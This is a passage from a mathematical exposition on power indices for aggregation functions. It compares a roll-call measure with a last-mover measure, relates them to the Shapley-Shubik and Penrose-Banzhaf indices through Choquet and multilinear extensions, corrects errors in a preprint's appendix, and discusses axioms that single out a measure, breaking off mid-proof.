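φ₁ = 1/3 · 1/12 + 1/6 · (1/4 − 1/8) + 1/6 · (1/3 − 1/6) + 1/3 · (1 − 1/2) = 35/144.

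The same calculation for the other two agents gives φ = (35/144, 50/144, 59/144), or about 0.24, 0.35 and 0.41. Kurz obtains these values from the original definition by computing an integral for each agent in each of the six orders. His integrals also show how much an agent's place in the order matters.

| | Speaks first | Speaks second | Speaks last | φ (average of the three) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
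| Supplier 1 | 1/2 | 7/48 | 1/12 | 35/144 |
| Supplier 2 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 50/144 |
| Supplier 3 | 3/4 | 5/16 | 1/6 | 59/144 |

The last-mover measure is the column for speaking last. In that column, supplier 3 is twice as important as supplier 1, but it is only one and a half times as important when each speaks first. The shares are therefore more equal under φ than under ψ.

Under some rules, early speakers do not make the larger cuts. The next table shows the average cut by position for some rules that treat three agents alike.

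| Rule | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Product | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Maximum | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Median | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Probability that at least two of three parts work | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each row sums to 1, so φ is 1/3 for every agent under every rule. The last-mover measure ranges from 1/4 to 1/2.

The idea of a coalition range is older than either of the two measures. Ben-Or and Linial used it for yes-or-no functions, as the probability that the result is still undecided after everyone outside the coalition has voted by fair coin toss. *The influence of variables on pseudo-Boolean functions with applications to game theory* (Marichal, 2000) studies it for functions that assign a real number to every combination of yes-or-no votes. In work on decisions with several criteria, Marichal also defined it for a family of real-valued rules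 that includes weighted means, minima and maxima.

The link to φ came later, when Kurz and colleagues derived the Shapley formula in 2019. Kurz, Moyouwou and Touyem (2020) then named C the average game in *Axiomatizations for the Shapley-Shubik power index* and interpreted C(f,T) as the average strength of the coalition T.

Two different rules can have the same coalition ranges, and then each measure gives the agents the same importances under both rules. For example, under both the minimum and the maximum of n states, a non-empty coalition of t agents has a range of 1/(n − t + 1). More generally, replacing each state x with 1 − x and the outcome y with 1 − y leaves C unchanged. The suppliers of a machine that needs all its parts therefore have the same importances as the suppliers of a machine with the same number of parts that needs only one working part.

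### Weighted sums

For one large class of rules, the two measures agree and require no calculation. Suppose the outcome is a weighted sum of functions that each depend on one agent,

f = w₁f₁(x₁) + … + wₙfₙ(xₙ).

The weights are non-negative and sum to one, and each fᵢ is a monotone function from [0,1] to [0,1] with fᵢ(0) = 0 and fᵢ(1) = 1. Kurz proves that φᵢ(f) = ψᵢ(f) = wᵢ for every agent.

To see why, let T be the set of agents who have not yet spoken. The other agents contribute the same terms to the highest and the lowest possible outcome, so these terms cancel in the difference. Each agent i in T adds wᵢfᵢ(1) − wᵢfᵢ(0) = wᵢ to the length of the range, so the length is the total weight of T, whatever the others have announced. When agent i speaks, the range therefore becomes shorter by wᵢ. This holds in every position, including the last, so φᵢ = ψ̃ᵢ = wᵢ. The values ψ̃ᵢ already sum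 to one, so normalising does not change them.

In a weighted mean, each fᵢ(xᵢ) is simply xᵢ, and an agent's importance is its weight. The result also covers rules such as (x₁² + 2x₂² + 3x₃²)/6, where the importances are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The squares have no effect because only the total change in each fᵢ between 0 and 1 matters.

An agent's weight can thus be a poor guide to its importance only if the agent's effect on the outcome depends on what the others do. In the machine example, a more reliable part from one supplier is worth more if the other suppliers' parts are reliable too.

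### Why the roll-call measure sums to one

*Measuring Voting Power in Convex Policy Spaces* stated the efficiency of φ only as a conjecture. Kurz later proved it with a short argument.

Fix an order and a state for every agent. Let L₀ be the length of the range of possible outcomes before anyone has spoken, and Lₖ its length after k agents have spoken. The k-th speaker's cut is Lₖ₋₁ − Lₖ, so the sum of all the cuts is

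(L₀ − L₁) + (L₁ − L₂) + … + (Lₙ₋₁ − Lₙ) = L₀ − Lₙ.

When the cuts are added, the intermediate lengths cancel, leaving L₀ − Lₙ. Since L₀ = 1 and Lₙ = 0, the cuts sum to 1 for every order and every set of states, so their averages also sum to 1.

Nothing in this argument depends on how likely the various states are.

Three other properties from yes-or-no voting also carry over. A null agent's announcement moves neither end of the range, so its importance is zero. Equivalent agents make the same average cut, because swapping their places and their states changes nothing. For transfer, take any two rules f and g. For every set of states, the larger and the smaller of the two outcomes add up to the sum of both:

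max(f,g) + min(f,g) = f + g.

The roll-call measure is calculated by adding, subtracting and averaging values of the rule, so the importances add up in the same way. With real-valued states, however, these four properties no longer single out one measure.

### What the last-mover values add up to

The last-mover measure has all of these properties except efficiency. The proof above adds up the cuts that different agents make in the same roll call. Only one agent can be last in each roll call, so the values ψ̃ᵢ come from different roll calls and the intermediate lengths do not cancel.

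The agents' values can add up to less or more than 1. For a product of n states, an agent can move the outcome between 0 and the product of the other n − 1 states, which averages 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, so the total is n/2ⁿ⁻¹. This is 1 for two agents, 3/4 for three and about 0.02 for ten. If f is the probability that at least two of three parts work, each agent's value is 1/2 and the total is 3/2. For the maximum of n states, each agent can move the outcome by 1/n on average, so the total is 1 for any n.

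Dividing by the total gives shares that are easy to compare within one system, but it has three costs.

First, the shares do not measure how far an agent can move the outcome. Every agent has a share of 1/10 in both the arithmetic mean and the product of ten states, yet an agent can move the mean by 1/10 and the product by only 1/512 on average.

Second, an agent's share can change even when its own ability to move the outcome stays the same. Suppose supplier 2 provides ten parts instead of two, so the machine runs with probability x₁x₂¹⁰. Supplier 2 can still move the outcome between 0 and x₁, and ψ̃₂ is still 1/2. But ψ̃₁ falls from 1/3 to 1/11, because ten parts of random quality seldom all work. Supplier 2's share therefore rises from 3/5 to 11/13.

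Third, the normalised measure loses the transfer property. A counterexample is f = x₁x₂ and g = x₁x₃, for which the larger outcome is x₁ · max(x₂,x₃) and the smaller is x₁ · min(x₂,x₃). Agent 1 has the following importances.

| Rule | φ₁ | ψ̃₁ | ψ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| g | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| max(f,g) | 23/36 | 2/3 | 4/7 |
| min(f,g) | 13/36 | 1/3 | 2/5 |

Agent 1's values for the maximum and the minimum sum to 1 under φ and ψ̃, as do those for f and g. The agents' ψ̃ values total 7/6 for the maximum and 5/6 for the minimum. Normalising therefore divides agent 1's two values by different numbers, and under ψ they sum to 34/35.

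If a system's outcome is a mixture of two rules, say 10% of one and 90% of the other, then each agent's φ and ψ̃ are the same mixture of its values under the two rules. This does not generally hold for the normalised measure ψ, for the same reason as before.

### Choosing between the measures

With two agents, φ and ψ̃ always produce the same ranking, because φ₁ − φ₂ = ψ̃₁ − ψ̃₂. With more agents the rankings can differ. Suppose a funding agency scores a project by giving 10% weight to a reviewer's grade and 90% to the probability that five independent stages of the project all succeed:

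f = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆.

In a product of five states, each agent has a roll-call value of 1/5 and a last-mover value of 1/16. The mixture property then gives each agent's importance in the whole score.

| | φ | ψ̃ | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Each stage | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

A stage is nearly twice as important as the reviewer under φ, but only a little over half as important under ψ̃. Both results make sense. If the agency first learns the probability that one stage succeeds, the range of possible scores shrinks by 0.45 on average, whereas the reviewer's grade always shrinks it by 0.1. But once the other four stages' probabilities are fixed, their product is usually small, so the fifth stage can't change the score much, while the reviewer can still change it by 0.1.

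The roll-call measure therefore suits questions about how much learning an agent's state can be expected to narrow down the outcome when one does not know which other states will already be known. A grid operator whose weather forecasts arrive in an unpredictable order might use it to assess how much each forecast contributes. Since the values sum to one, they can also be used to divide a fixed amount, such as a budget for forecasts or the credit for a joint result. If the order is known, there is no reason to average over all orders. When supplier 1 always reports before supplier 2 in the two-supplier machine, the average cuts are 1/2 each, not 5/12 and 7/12.

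The last-mover measure suits questions about control. Kurz calls this the strategic point of view. Someone considering bribing a committee member, or an engineer worried that one component may fail or be attacked, wants to know how far that agent could move the outcome with everything else fixed. The unnormalised values suit this purpose because they are distances on the outcome's own scale. In the tax committee, ψ̃ᵢ = 1/3 means that a member can move the rate by a third of 40 percentage points, or about 13 points, on average. The unnormalised values also let one compare two designs for the same system and choose the one in which no component can do much harm. Neither the normalised values nor φ would help with that choice.

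The fixed total of φ is also its main weakness. Kurz and colleagues work out a system in which two agents each choose one of three levels, written here as 0, 1/2 and 1. The outcome is 1 if either agent chooses 1, and otherwise it equals agent 2's choice. If all levels are equally likely, φ = (5/12, 7/12), exactly as for x₁x₂². But agents 1 and 2 can move the outcome by 1/2 and 2/3 on average, compared with 1/3 and 1/2 for x₁x₂². Both agents have more control in the first system, but φ does not reflect this because one agent's value can rise only if another's falls.

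The last-mover measure has the opposite weakness, since it measures the effect of only one agent at a time. In a product of ten states, no agent can move the outcome by more than 1/512 on average, although all ten together control it completely. The roll-call measure accounts for this joint control, because an agent who speaks early also reduces what later agents can achieve together.

If particular agents may collude, it is better to calculate their coalition range directly than to add up their individual values. In the machine with three suppliers, suppliers 1 and 2 can move the outcome by 1/12 and 1/8 on average when they act alone. These values sum to 5/24, but together the two suppliers can move it by 1/4. For the maximum of three fault levels, the sum is too large. Two components have values of 1/3 each but a joint range of only 1/2, since either can raise the fault level to 1 without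 the other.

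## Turning a yes-or-no rule into a real-valued one

Many organisations that have a rule for yes-or-no votes also need one for choosing numbers. Directors who vote on ordinary motions by weight, for example, may also have to agree on a dividend. A simple game v gives an outcome only when every state is 0 or 1, so it has to be extended to the states in between. An extension of v is an aggregation function f whose outcome is v(S) whenever the agents in S are at 1 and all the others are at 0. Every simple game has infinitely many extensions, and the two standard ones are the Choquet and multilinear extensions. The roll-call measure φ equals the Shapley-Shubik index of v for both, but the last-mover measure ψ̃ generally differs between them.

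Suppose three directors hold 2, 1 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 3. In this game, written [3; 2,1,1], a motion passes if the first director and at least one other director support it. The Shapley-Shubik indices are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and the Penrose-Banzhaf indices are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4.

### The Choquet extension

The Choquet extension amounts to holding a separate vote at every level t between 0 and 1. The question at level t is whether the outcome should be at least t, and an agent votes yes if its own state is at least t. The outcome is the total length of the levels at which the yes-voters win:

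f(x) = ∫₀¹ v({i : xᵢ ≥ t}) dt.

As t rises, agents can only switch from yes to no, so the vote passes up to some level and fails above it. The outcome is the highest level that passes. If the three directors want dividends of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, on a scale from 0 (no dividend) to 1 (the largest possible dividend), the votes go as follows.

| Level t | Agents who vote yes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | 1, 2 and 3 | passes |
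| 0.5 to 0.6 | 1 and 3 | passes |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 1 | fails |
| Above 0.8 | none | fails |

The outcome is 0.6. For any states, the rule is f = min(x₁, max(x₂, x₃)).

The formula is a special case of the Choquet integral, which comes from capacity theory. Marichal uses the integral to combine scores on several criteria that interact. In that setting, v(S) can be any number from 0 to 1 and gives the joint weight of the criteria in S. If v(S) is the sum of their individual weights, the Choquet integral is the weighted mean of the scores.

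### The multilinear extension

The game theorist Guillermo Owen studied the multilinear extension in 1972. It treats each state as the probability that the agent votes yes, independently of the others, and its outcome is the probability that the yes-voters win:

f(x) = Σ v(S) · Π xᵢ · Π (1 − xⱼ).

The sum runs over all coalitions S. The first product runs over the agents i in S, and the second over the agents j outside S. If agents 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, the winning coalitions {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,2,3} form with probabilities 0.16, 0.24 and 0.24, so the outcome is 0.64.

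Both extensions can also be built from unanimity games, in which all members of a fixed group must agree. The directors' game is the unanimity game of {1,2} plus that of {1,3} minus that of {1,2,3}. The Choquet extension replaces each unanimity game by the minimum of the group's states:

min(x₁,x₂) + min(x₁,x₃) − min(x₁,x₂,x₃) = 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.6.

The multilinear extension replaces it by their product:

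x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ − x₁x₂x₃ = 0.40 + 0.48 − 0.24 = 0.64.

The suitable extension depends on what the states mean. Marichal proves that Choquet integrals are the only rules with four properties: they are linear in v, they never fall when a state rises, applying the same linear rescaling to all states rescales the outcome in the same way, and the outcome is v(S) when the agents in S are at 1 and the others at 0. The multilinear extension lacks only the rescaling property. For example, halving both states in x₁x₂ divides the outcome by four. If all three directors want a dividend of 0.5, the Choquet outcome is 0.5 and the multilinear outcome is 0.375. A dividend of 0.375 would be odd, but 0.375 is the correct probability that a motion passes when each director is 50% likely to support it.

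### Weighted medians

A weighted median is the Choquet extension of the weighted game in which a coalition wins if it holds more than half of the total weight, provided that no coalition holds exactly half. Let m be the median. The agents with states above m hold less than half of the weight, so the vote fails at every level above m. The agents with states below m also hold less than half, so those with states of at least m hold more than half. The vote therefore passes at every level up to m, which makes m the highest level that passes.

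The games that arise this way are the weighted constant-sum games, in which exactly one of any coalition and its complement wins. Quotas other than one half give other weighted quantiles. With a two-thirds quota, for example, the outcome is the highest level that has the support of agents with at least two thirds of the weight.

Two rules from the previous section extend the same game, [2; 1,1,1], but have different last-mover values. The median of three states is the game's Choquet extension and has a last-mover value of 1/3. The probability that at least two of three parts work is its multilinear extension and has a last-mover value of 1/2.

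### The last-mover measure depends on the extension

Suppose the agents' states are independent and uniformly distributed on [0,1], and the rule is extended with the Choquet extension. For each level t, let S be the set of agents other than i whose states are at least t. Moving agent i from 0 to 1 changes the result at level t exactly when S is a swing. The distance agent i can move the outcome is therefore the total length of the levels at which S is a swing. So ψ̃ᵢ is the probability that S is a swing when t and the other agents' states are all random.

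These are n independent, uniformly distributed numbers, so all orders of them are equally likely. Listed from highest to lowest, they form a random order in which t takes the place of agent i and S contains the agents ahead of it. The probability of a swing is then the Shapley-Shubik index, and

ψ̃ᵢ(f) = SSIᵢ(v).

One can also fix t and calculate the swing probability for that level. Each other agent votes yes with probability p = 1 − t, so the probability that the yes-voters among them are exactly the coalition S is p^|S| · (1 − p)^(n−1−|S|). The average of this probability over all p from 0 to 1 is |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)!/n!, which is the factor in the Shapley-Shubik formula. The index is therefore the swing probability averaged over all p, a result known as Owen's diagonal formula. The slope of the multilinear extension in agent i's state equals the swing probability when all the states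 are p, and the points where all states are equal form the diagonal of the cube [0,1]ⁿ.

In the directors' game, agent 1 has a swing if at least one of the other two votes yes. This has probability 1 − (1 − p)², which averages 2/3. Agent 2 has a swing if agent 1 votes yes and agent 3 votes no. This has probability p(1 − p), which averages 1/6.

With the multilinear extension, the amount by which agent i can move the outcome is the probability that its vote is decisive when each other agent votes yes with probability equal to its state. The states are independent with mean 1/2, so averaging over them gives every coalition of the other agents the same probability, 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. Therefore ψ̃ᵢ(f) is the Penrose-Banzhaf index of v. Kurz credits both this result and the one for the Choquet extension to the book *Aggregation Functions*.

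For [4; 3,1,1,1,1], the swing probabilities vary considerably with p.

| Yes-probability p | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Average over all p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large agent | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Each small agent | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The multilinear extension gives the p = 0.5 column, and the Choquet extension gives the last column. The Choquet values are lower because they include levels near 0 and 1, where the small agents usually agree with each other and can outvote the large one.

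The difference can be large. In the earlier example, one shareholder owns 400 of a company's 1,000 shares and 600 others own one each. If each shareholder names a dividend between 0 and 1, and the company pays the highest one that 501 votes support, the large shareholder can move the dividend from about 0.17 to about 0.83 by naming 1 instead of 0. Its ψ̃ is therefore about 0.67. If the states are instead probabilities of voting for a motion, the large shareholder can move the motion's chance of passing from practically 0 to practically 1, so its ψ̃ is almost 1.

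On the Choquet extension, ψ̃ always sums to one, so it needs no normalising. Although ψ̃ generalises the Penrose-Banzhaf index, it gives the Shapley-Shubik index here because it keeps the idea of moving last but not the assumption that each agent says yes with probability 1/2. When states are uniformly distributed, that probability is 1/2 only at the middle level.

### The roll-call measure does not

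For the Choquet extension, given an order of the agents and a state for each, the votes at each level t form an ordinary yes-or-no roll call with exactly one pivot. The result at that level stays open until the pivot votes. The length of the range of possible outcomes is the total length of the levels still open, so an agent's cut is the total length of the levels at which it is the pivot.

For example, the members of the tax committee from the previous section want 38%, 18% and 26%, speak in that order, and adopt the median. Members 1 and 2 both vote yes at levels from 10% to 18% and both vote no at levels from 38% to 50%, so member 2 is the pivot in both ranges. Between 18% and 38% they disagree, so member 3 is the pivot. Member 2 therefore cuts 8 + 12 = 20 points and member 3 cuts the other 20.

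Now average over all orders and states. At level t, every agent votes yes with probability 1 − t, independently of the others. Agent i's chance of being the pivot is its Shapley-Shubik index whatever the yes-probability, as Felsenthal and Machover showed, so it is the same at every level. The levels have a total length of one, and hence

φᵢ(f) = SSIᵢ(v).

The multilinear extension gives the same result. After some agents have announced their states, the highest possible outcome is the probability of winning if all the remaining agents vote yes, and the lowest is that probability if they all vote no. The difference is the probability that the vote is still open. Averaged over the announced states, it is the probability that a roll call is still open when agents vote by tossing fair coins. Agent i's average cut is its chance of being the pivot in such a roll call, which is SSIᵢ(v).

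The next table shows the average cut by the large agent in [4; 3,1,1,1,1] for each place in the order.

| Place of the large agent | Choquet extension | Multilinear extension |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Third | 5/6 | 3/4 |
| Fourth | 9/10 | 7/8 |
| Fifth | 3/5 | 7/8 |
| Average | 3/5 | 3/5 |

The averages are the values of φ, and the entries for the fifth place are the values of ψ̃. Under the Choquet extension, the large agent cuts more in the middle places and less in the last one. To find φ, one can thus calculate the Shapley-Shubik index of the yes-or-no rule without choosing between the two extensions. The choice matters for ψ̃ or when the order is known in advance.

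The choice of extension also matters for collusion. Marichal gives a formula for the coalition range of any group T under the Choquet integral, which for a simple game averages the group's joint swing probability over all p. In [4; 3,1,1,1,1], two small agents acting together change the result with probability p(1 − p), so their coalition range is 1/6 under the Choquet extension, less than the sum of their separate values, 1/5. Under the multilinear extension, it is 1/4, which equals the sum of their separate values. This holds for any pair, because under fair coin tosses a pair's joint swing probability is the sum of its members' own.

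### Kurz's conjecture on weighted medians

*Measuring Voting Power in Convex Policy Spaces* stated without proof that φ for a weighted median equals the Shapley-Shubik index of the corresponding weighted game. The result for φ proves this. That paper confirmed the claim for [3; 2,1,1,1] by integrating over the states in all 24 orders. The large agent's average cuts in the four places are 0, 2/3, 5/6 and 1/2, so its importance is 1/2, and each small agent's is 1/6.

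Kurz later presented the statement as a conjecture and tested it by computer on every weighted constant-sum game with up to nine agents. It held in all of them. There are 175,428 such games with nine agents, if games that differ only in the agents' labels are counted as one.

φ equals the Shapley-Shubik index for every weighted median with a unique median, because such a median is a Choquet extension and the equality holds for all Choquet extensions. The proof covers any quota, as well as simple games without weights.

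The conjecture also follows from a remark by Kurz and colleagues about any extension of simple games that is linear in v and keeps null agents null and equivalent agents equivalent. In a unanimity game, the members of the group whose agreement is required are equivalent and everyone else is null, so φ of the extension equals the Shapley-Shubik index. Every simple game is a linear combination of unanimity games, and both φ and the extension are linear, so the equality holds for every simple game. The Choquet and multilinear extensions both meet the conditions, since the minimum and the product are symmetric in the members of the group.

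If some coalition holds exactly half of the weight, the median may be the value halfway between two states. As long as every weight is positive, this rule is the average of two Choquet extensions, one for the game in which half of the weight is enough to win and one for the game in which it is not. With weights of 2, 1 and 1, the extensions are max(x₁, min(x₂,x₃)) and min(x₁, max(x₂,x₃)). A coalition wins in one game exactly when its complement loses in the other, so both games have the same Shapley-Shubik indices. In this example the indices are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and φ and ψ̃ for the median have the same values.

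Kurz also derived a formula for ψ̃ on weighted medians and asked whether it could serve as a new power index for simple games. The formula applies only when no agent can win alone and any n − 1 agents can win together, and in that case it is the Shapley-Shubik index.

### Wrong figures in Kurz's appendix

The appendix of Kurz's preprint gives values of the last-mover measure for three weighted medians, but only the set for [3; 2,1,1,1] is correct, with values 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. Kurz notes that these values match both the Shapley-Shubik index and the normalised Penrose-Banzhaf index. This example therefore cannot show which of the two indices ψ̃ equals on weighted medians.

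The two indices differ for the game [4; 3,1,1,1,1], so it can distinguish between them. The preprint gives 12/32 for the large agent and 5/32 for each small one, which match neither index. The large agent's value can be checked directly. If it reports 1, the median is the highest of the four small agents' states, which averages 4/5. If it reports 0, the median is the lowest, which averages 1/5. The large agent can therefore move the outcome by 3/5 on average.

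To find a small agent's value, let y be the large agent's state. If y lies between the lowest and highest states of the other three small agents, the small agent cannot move the median. If y is below all three, the small agent can move the median between y and the lowest of them. If y is above all three, the small agent can move the median between the highest of them and y. Each of these last two cases has probability 1/4, and the gap averages 1/5, which gives 2 · 1/4 · 1/5 = 1/10. The correct values, 3/5 for the large agent and 1/10 for each small agent, are the Shapley-Shubik indices, and Kurz's formula also gives them.

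The third example is [4; 3,2,1,1]. Kurz, Moyouwou and Touyem (2020), in *Axiomatizations for the Shapley-Shubik power index for games with several levels*, list its winning coalitions, which are the same as those of [3; 2,1,1,1]. Agents 2, 3 and 4 are therefore equivalent, and the correct values are again 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. The preprint instead gives 1/10, 1/30, 1/15 and 1/15, which would make agent 2 less important than agents 3 and 4 despite its greater weight. From this, the preprint concludes that importance can fall as weight rises.

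The preprint warns that its values for [4; 3,2,1,1] hold only if the calculation is correct, but the conclusion about weights fails for every weighted median with a unique median. A winning coalition still wins if an agent with more weight replaces one with less, so the heavier agent's Shapley-Shubik index, and therefore its ψ̃, is at least as high.

### Other extensions

The simplest extension turns the states back into votes. An agent votes yes if its state is at least some threshold τ, and the outcome is 1 if the yes-voters win and 0 otherwise. Kurz and colleagues prove, for a version that differs only at the threshold itself, that φ equals the Shapley-Shubik index for every τ strictly between 0 and 1. The last-mover measure ψ̃ is the swing probability at p = 1 − τ. At τ = 0.5 it is the Penrose-Banzhaf index, but at τ = 0.9 it is only 0.34 for the large agent in [4; 3,1,1,1,1]. If only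 a state of exactly 1 counts as a yes, φ is still the Shapley-Shubik index, but ψ̃ is zero for every agent in this game.

Some extensions change φ. For example, the rule x₁x₂² extends the game in which both agents must agree. The agents are equivalent in that game, and each has a φ of 1/2. They are no longer equivalent in the extension, where φ is 5/12 for agent 1 and 7/12 for agent 2.

The problem is harder to see in the rule x₁ · max(x₂,x₃), which extends the directors' game and treats agents 2 and 3 alike. Its φ₁ is 23/36, while the Shapley-Shubik index is 24/36. The rule equals x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ − x₁ · min(x₂,x₃). The last term corresponds to the unanimity game of all three agents, in which the agents are equivalent, but x₁ · min(x₂,x₃) treats agent 1 differently from the other two. For rules like these, one has to calculate φ from f, because the yes-or-no game does not determine it.

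## Which axioms single out a measure

Anyone who uses φ to divide a budget or rank suppliers may have to defend it against a critic who prefers another formula. An axiomatic characterisation helps because it proves that φ is the only measure with all the properties on a list, so a critic who wants different importances must say which property to give up. Listing the good properties of φ without such a proof is a weaker defence, because the critic's formula may share them.

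For yes-or-no votes, Dubey's four axioms (efficiency, symmetry, the null property and transfer) single out the Shapley-Shubik index. The roll-call measure φ satisfies all four, and *Measuring Voting Power in Convex Policy Spaces* conjectures that no other measure for real-valued states does. Kurz and colleagues disproved this conjecture in 2019.

### Other measures with the same properties

The cuts in a roll call sum to one for each set of states separately. The null property and transfer can also be proved for each set separately, so none of these properties depends on averaging over the states. Symmetry only requires that the announced states be assigned in the same way for all agents. We can therefore set every announced state to the same number α and average only over the orders. We call the result φ^α.

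Take the machine with two suppliers, f = x₁x₂². If supplier 1 speaks first, it cuts the range from 1 to α. If it speaks second, it removes the remaining range of α². Its importance is therefore

φ₁^α(f) = (1 − α + α²)/2 = 1/2 − (α − α²)/2.

This equals the 5/12 that φ assigns only if α is 1/2 ± 1/(2√3), or about 0.21 or 0.79.

Kurz and colleagues give two more kinds of alternative. The first replaces the uniform distribution with any symmetric density, one that stays the same when agents swap their states. The second applies φ to f² instead of f. Squaring an aggregation function gives another aggregation function, in which null agents stay null and equivalent agents stay equivalent. Squaring also preserves transfer, because the square of the larger of two outcomes is the larger of their squares.

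| Measure | Supplier 1 | Supplier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| φ | 5/12 ≈ 0.417 | 7/12 ≈ 0.583 |
| All announced states fixed at 0, or all at 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All announced states fixed at 1/2 | 3/8 = 0.375 | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| Independent states with density 6x(1 − x) | 2/5 = 0.4 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| φ applied to f² | 13/30 ≈ 0.433 | 17/30 ≈ 0.567 |

In yes-or-no votes, these alternatives all equal the Shapley-Shubik index, because squaring does not change an outcome of 0 or 1 and the roll call gives the same result for any exchangeable votes.

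Adding the mixture property, under which a mixture of two rules has the same mixture of importances, still does not single out a measure. It excludes the measure based on f², because the square of a mixture is not the mixture of the squares. But φ^α has the property, as Kurz and colleagues noted in 2020. φ^α is also never negative and does not depend on how one labels the agents.

### Why the yes-or-no proof fails

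Dubey's proof uses transfer to reduce every simple game to unanimity games, where the other three axioms determine the index uniquely. *Measuring Voting Power in Convex Policy Spaces* suggested that a generalised unanimity game might be the key to proving the conjecture. The natural candidates are threshold rules, in which each agent has a threshold and the outcome is 1 if every agent's state is at least its threshold and 0 otherwise.

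If the agents have finitely many levels and the outcome is 0 or 1, the transfer axiom still determines every rule's importances from those of the threshold rules. This is because every such rule consists of threshold rules joined by "or", and the smaller of two threshold rules is again a threshold rule, in which each agent has the higher of its two thresholds.

The difficulty is that agents can now have different thresholds. Suppose an agency pays a fixed grant if reviewer 1's score is at least 0.4 and reviewer 2's score is at least 0.8. The reviewers are neither null nor equivalent. Efficiency requires their importances to sum to one, but the axioms do not determine how to divide that total between them. The roll-call measure gives them importances of 0.3 and 0.7. With announced states fixed at 1/2, the importances are 0 and 1, because a score of 1/2 from reviewer 1 leaves the result undecided,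 while the same score from reviewer 2 rules out the grant. With announced states fixed at 0.9, they are 1/2 each.

With finitely many levels and a yes-or-no outcome, one can choose any split of the total for each threshold rule, provided that swapping two agents' thresholds swaps their shares, equal thresholds get equal shares and a threshold of zero gets nothing. For example, dividing the total in proportion to the thresholds gives the reviewers 1/3 and 2/3. Transfer then extends the choice to all other rules, and the four axioms still hold. There is no such choice in an ordinary yes-or-no vote, because under each threshold rule an agent's yes vote is either required or irrelevant.

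The four classical axioms do not single out the Shapley–Shubik index when agents have several levels of approval and the outcome is yes or no, as a counterexample in the 2020 paper by Kurz and colleagues shows. Suppose the levels are 0, 1/2 and 1, and a motion passes when agent 1 chooses at least 1/2 and agent 2 chooses 1. The index is then (1/3, 2/3), but fixing the announced states at 1/2 gives (0, 1) and satisfies the same axioms. In 2019 Kurz and colleagues had stated that the four axioms were enough in this setting, citing *The Shapley–Shubik power index for games with several levels of approval* (2005), which introduced the index for any finite number of levels and axiomatised it in the spirit of Shapley and Dubey.

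### Homogeneous increments sharing

Kurz and colleagues' 2019 characterisation keeps efficiency and the null property but replaces symmetry and transfer with two new axioms, homogeneous increments sharing and discretizability.

Homogeneous increments sharing concerns a change to the rule that increases the range of a single coalition. Suppose three directors each give a manager a mark between 0 and 1. The company pays a bonus if all three give full marks, and nothing otherwise. Each director has an importance of 1/3. The company then changes the rule to also pay half the bonus if directors 1 and 2 give full marks and director 3 gives at least 0.6.

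Directors 1 and 2 together can now move the outcome by 1/2 whenever director 3's mark is between 0.6 and 1. No other coalition gains anything. Directors 1 and 3, for example, still need director 2 to give exactly full marks, which has probability zero.

In general, let S be a coalition and let D be a box of states for the agents outside S, with one interval for each of them. Suppose that a change to the rule increases the range of S by ε when the outsiders' states lie inside D, and leaves it unchanged when they lie outside. Suppose also that the ranges of all other coalitions stay the same whenever the remaining agents' states are strictly between 0 and 1. The axiom then requires that

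- each member of S gains λ(S) · ε · vol(D),
- each agent outside S loses γ(S) · ε · vol(D).

Here vol(D) is the volume of the box, which is the product of the lengths of its intervals. The constants λ(S) and γ(S) may depend on S, but not on ε, D or the rest of the rule. The axiom also covers the cases in which S is empty or contains everyone, where efficiency forces the change to be zero.

For φ and a coalition with s members, the constants are

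λ(S) = (s − 1)! · (n − s)! / n! and γ(S) = s! · (n − s − 1)! / n!.

The change raises the coalition range C(f,S) by ε · vol(D) and leaves all other coalition ranges unchanged. In the Shapley formula, C(f,S) has a plus sign for each member of S and a minus sign for each outsider, and the constants are the corresponding weights.

For the bonus, ε is 1/2 and the volume is 0.4, so their product is 0.2. With s = 2 and n = 3, the constants are 1/6 and 1/3. Directors 1 and 2 therefore gain 1/30 each, and director 3 loses 1/15. Their importances change from 10/30 each to 11/30, 11/30 and 8/30.

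Both kinds of proportionality are needed to exclude the earlier alternatives. The measure that fixes announced states at 1/2 violates proportionality to volume. Under this measure, the amendment makes no difference, because a mark of 1/2 from director 3 is outside the box, but it would have its full effect if the box began at 0.4 instead of 0.6. The measure based on f² violates proportionality to ε, because raising the outcome from 0 to 1/2 raises its square by 1/4, while raising it from 1/2 to 1 raises its square by 3/4.

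### How these axioms lead to φ

The proof for three or more agents first determines the constants. The example again starts with the rule that pays the bonus only if all three directors give full marks, and we assume for now that each has an importance of 1/3. If the company decides that full marks from directors 1 and 2 are enough, then ε and the volume are both 1. Director 3, the outsider, becomes null and must lose all of its importance, which is 1/3. By efficiency, directors 1 and 2 gain 1/6 each.

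The argument for a single director is similar. If the bonus requires full marks from director 1 and at least one other, the constants already found give importances of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. If full marks from director 1 alone are enough, the other two become null and lose 1/6 each, and director 1 gains 1/3. With more agents, the proof proceeds in the same way from the largest coalitions to the smallest.

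The initial 1/3 also needs a proof, because symmetry is not among the axioms. Let the unknown importances be p₁, p₂ and p₃.

1. If full marks from directors 1 and 2 become enough, director 3 becomes null. The outsider therefore loses p₃, and each member gains p₃/2.
2. If full marks from directors 1 and 3 become enough, the outsider loses p₂ and each member gains p₂/2.
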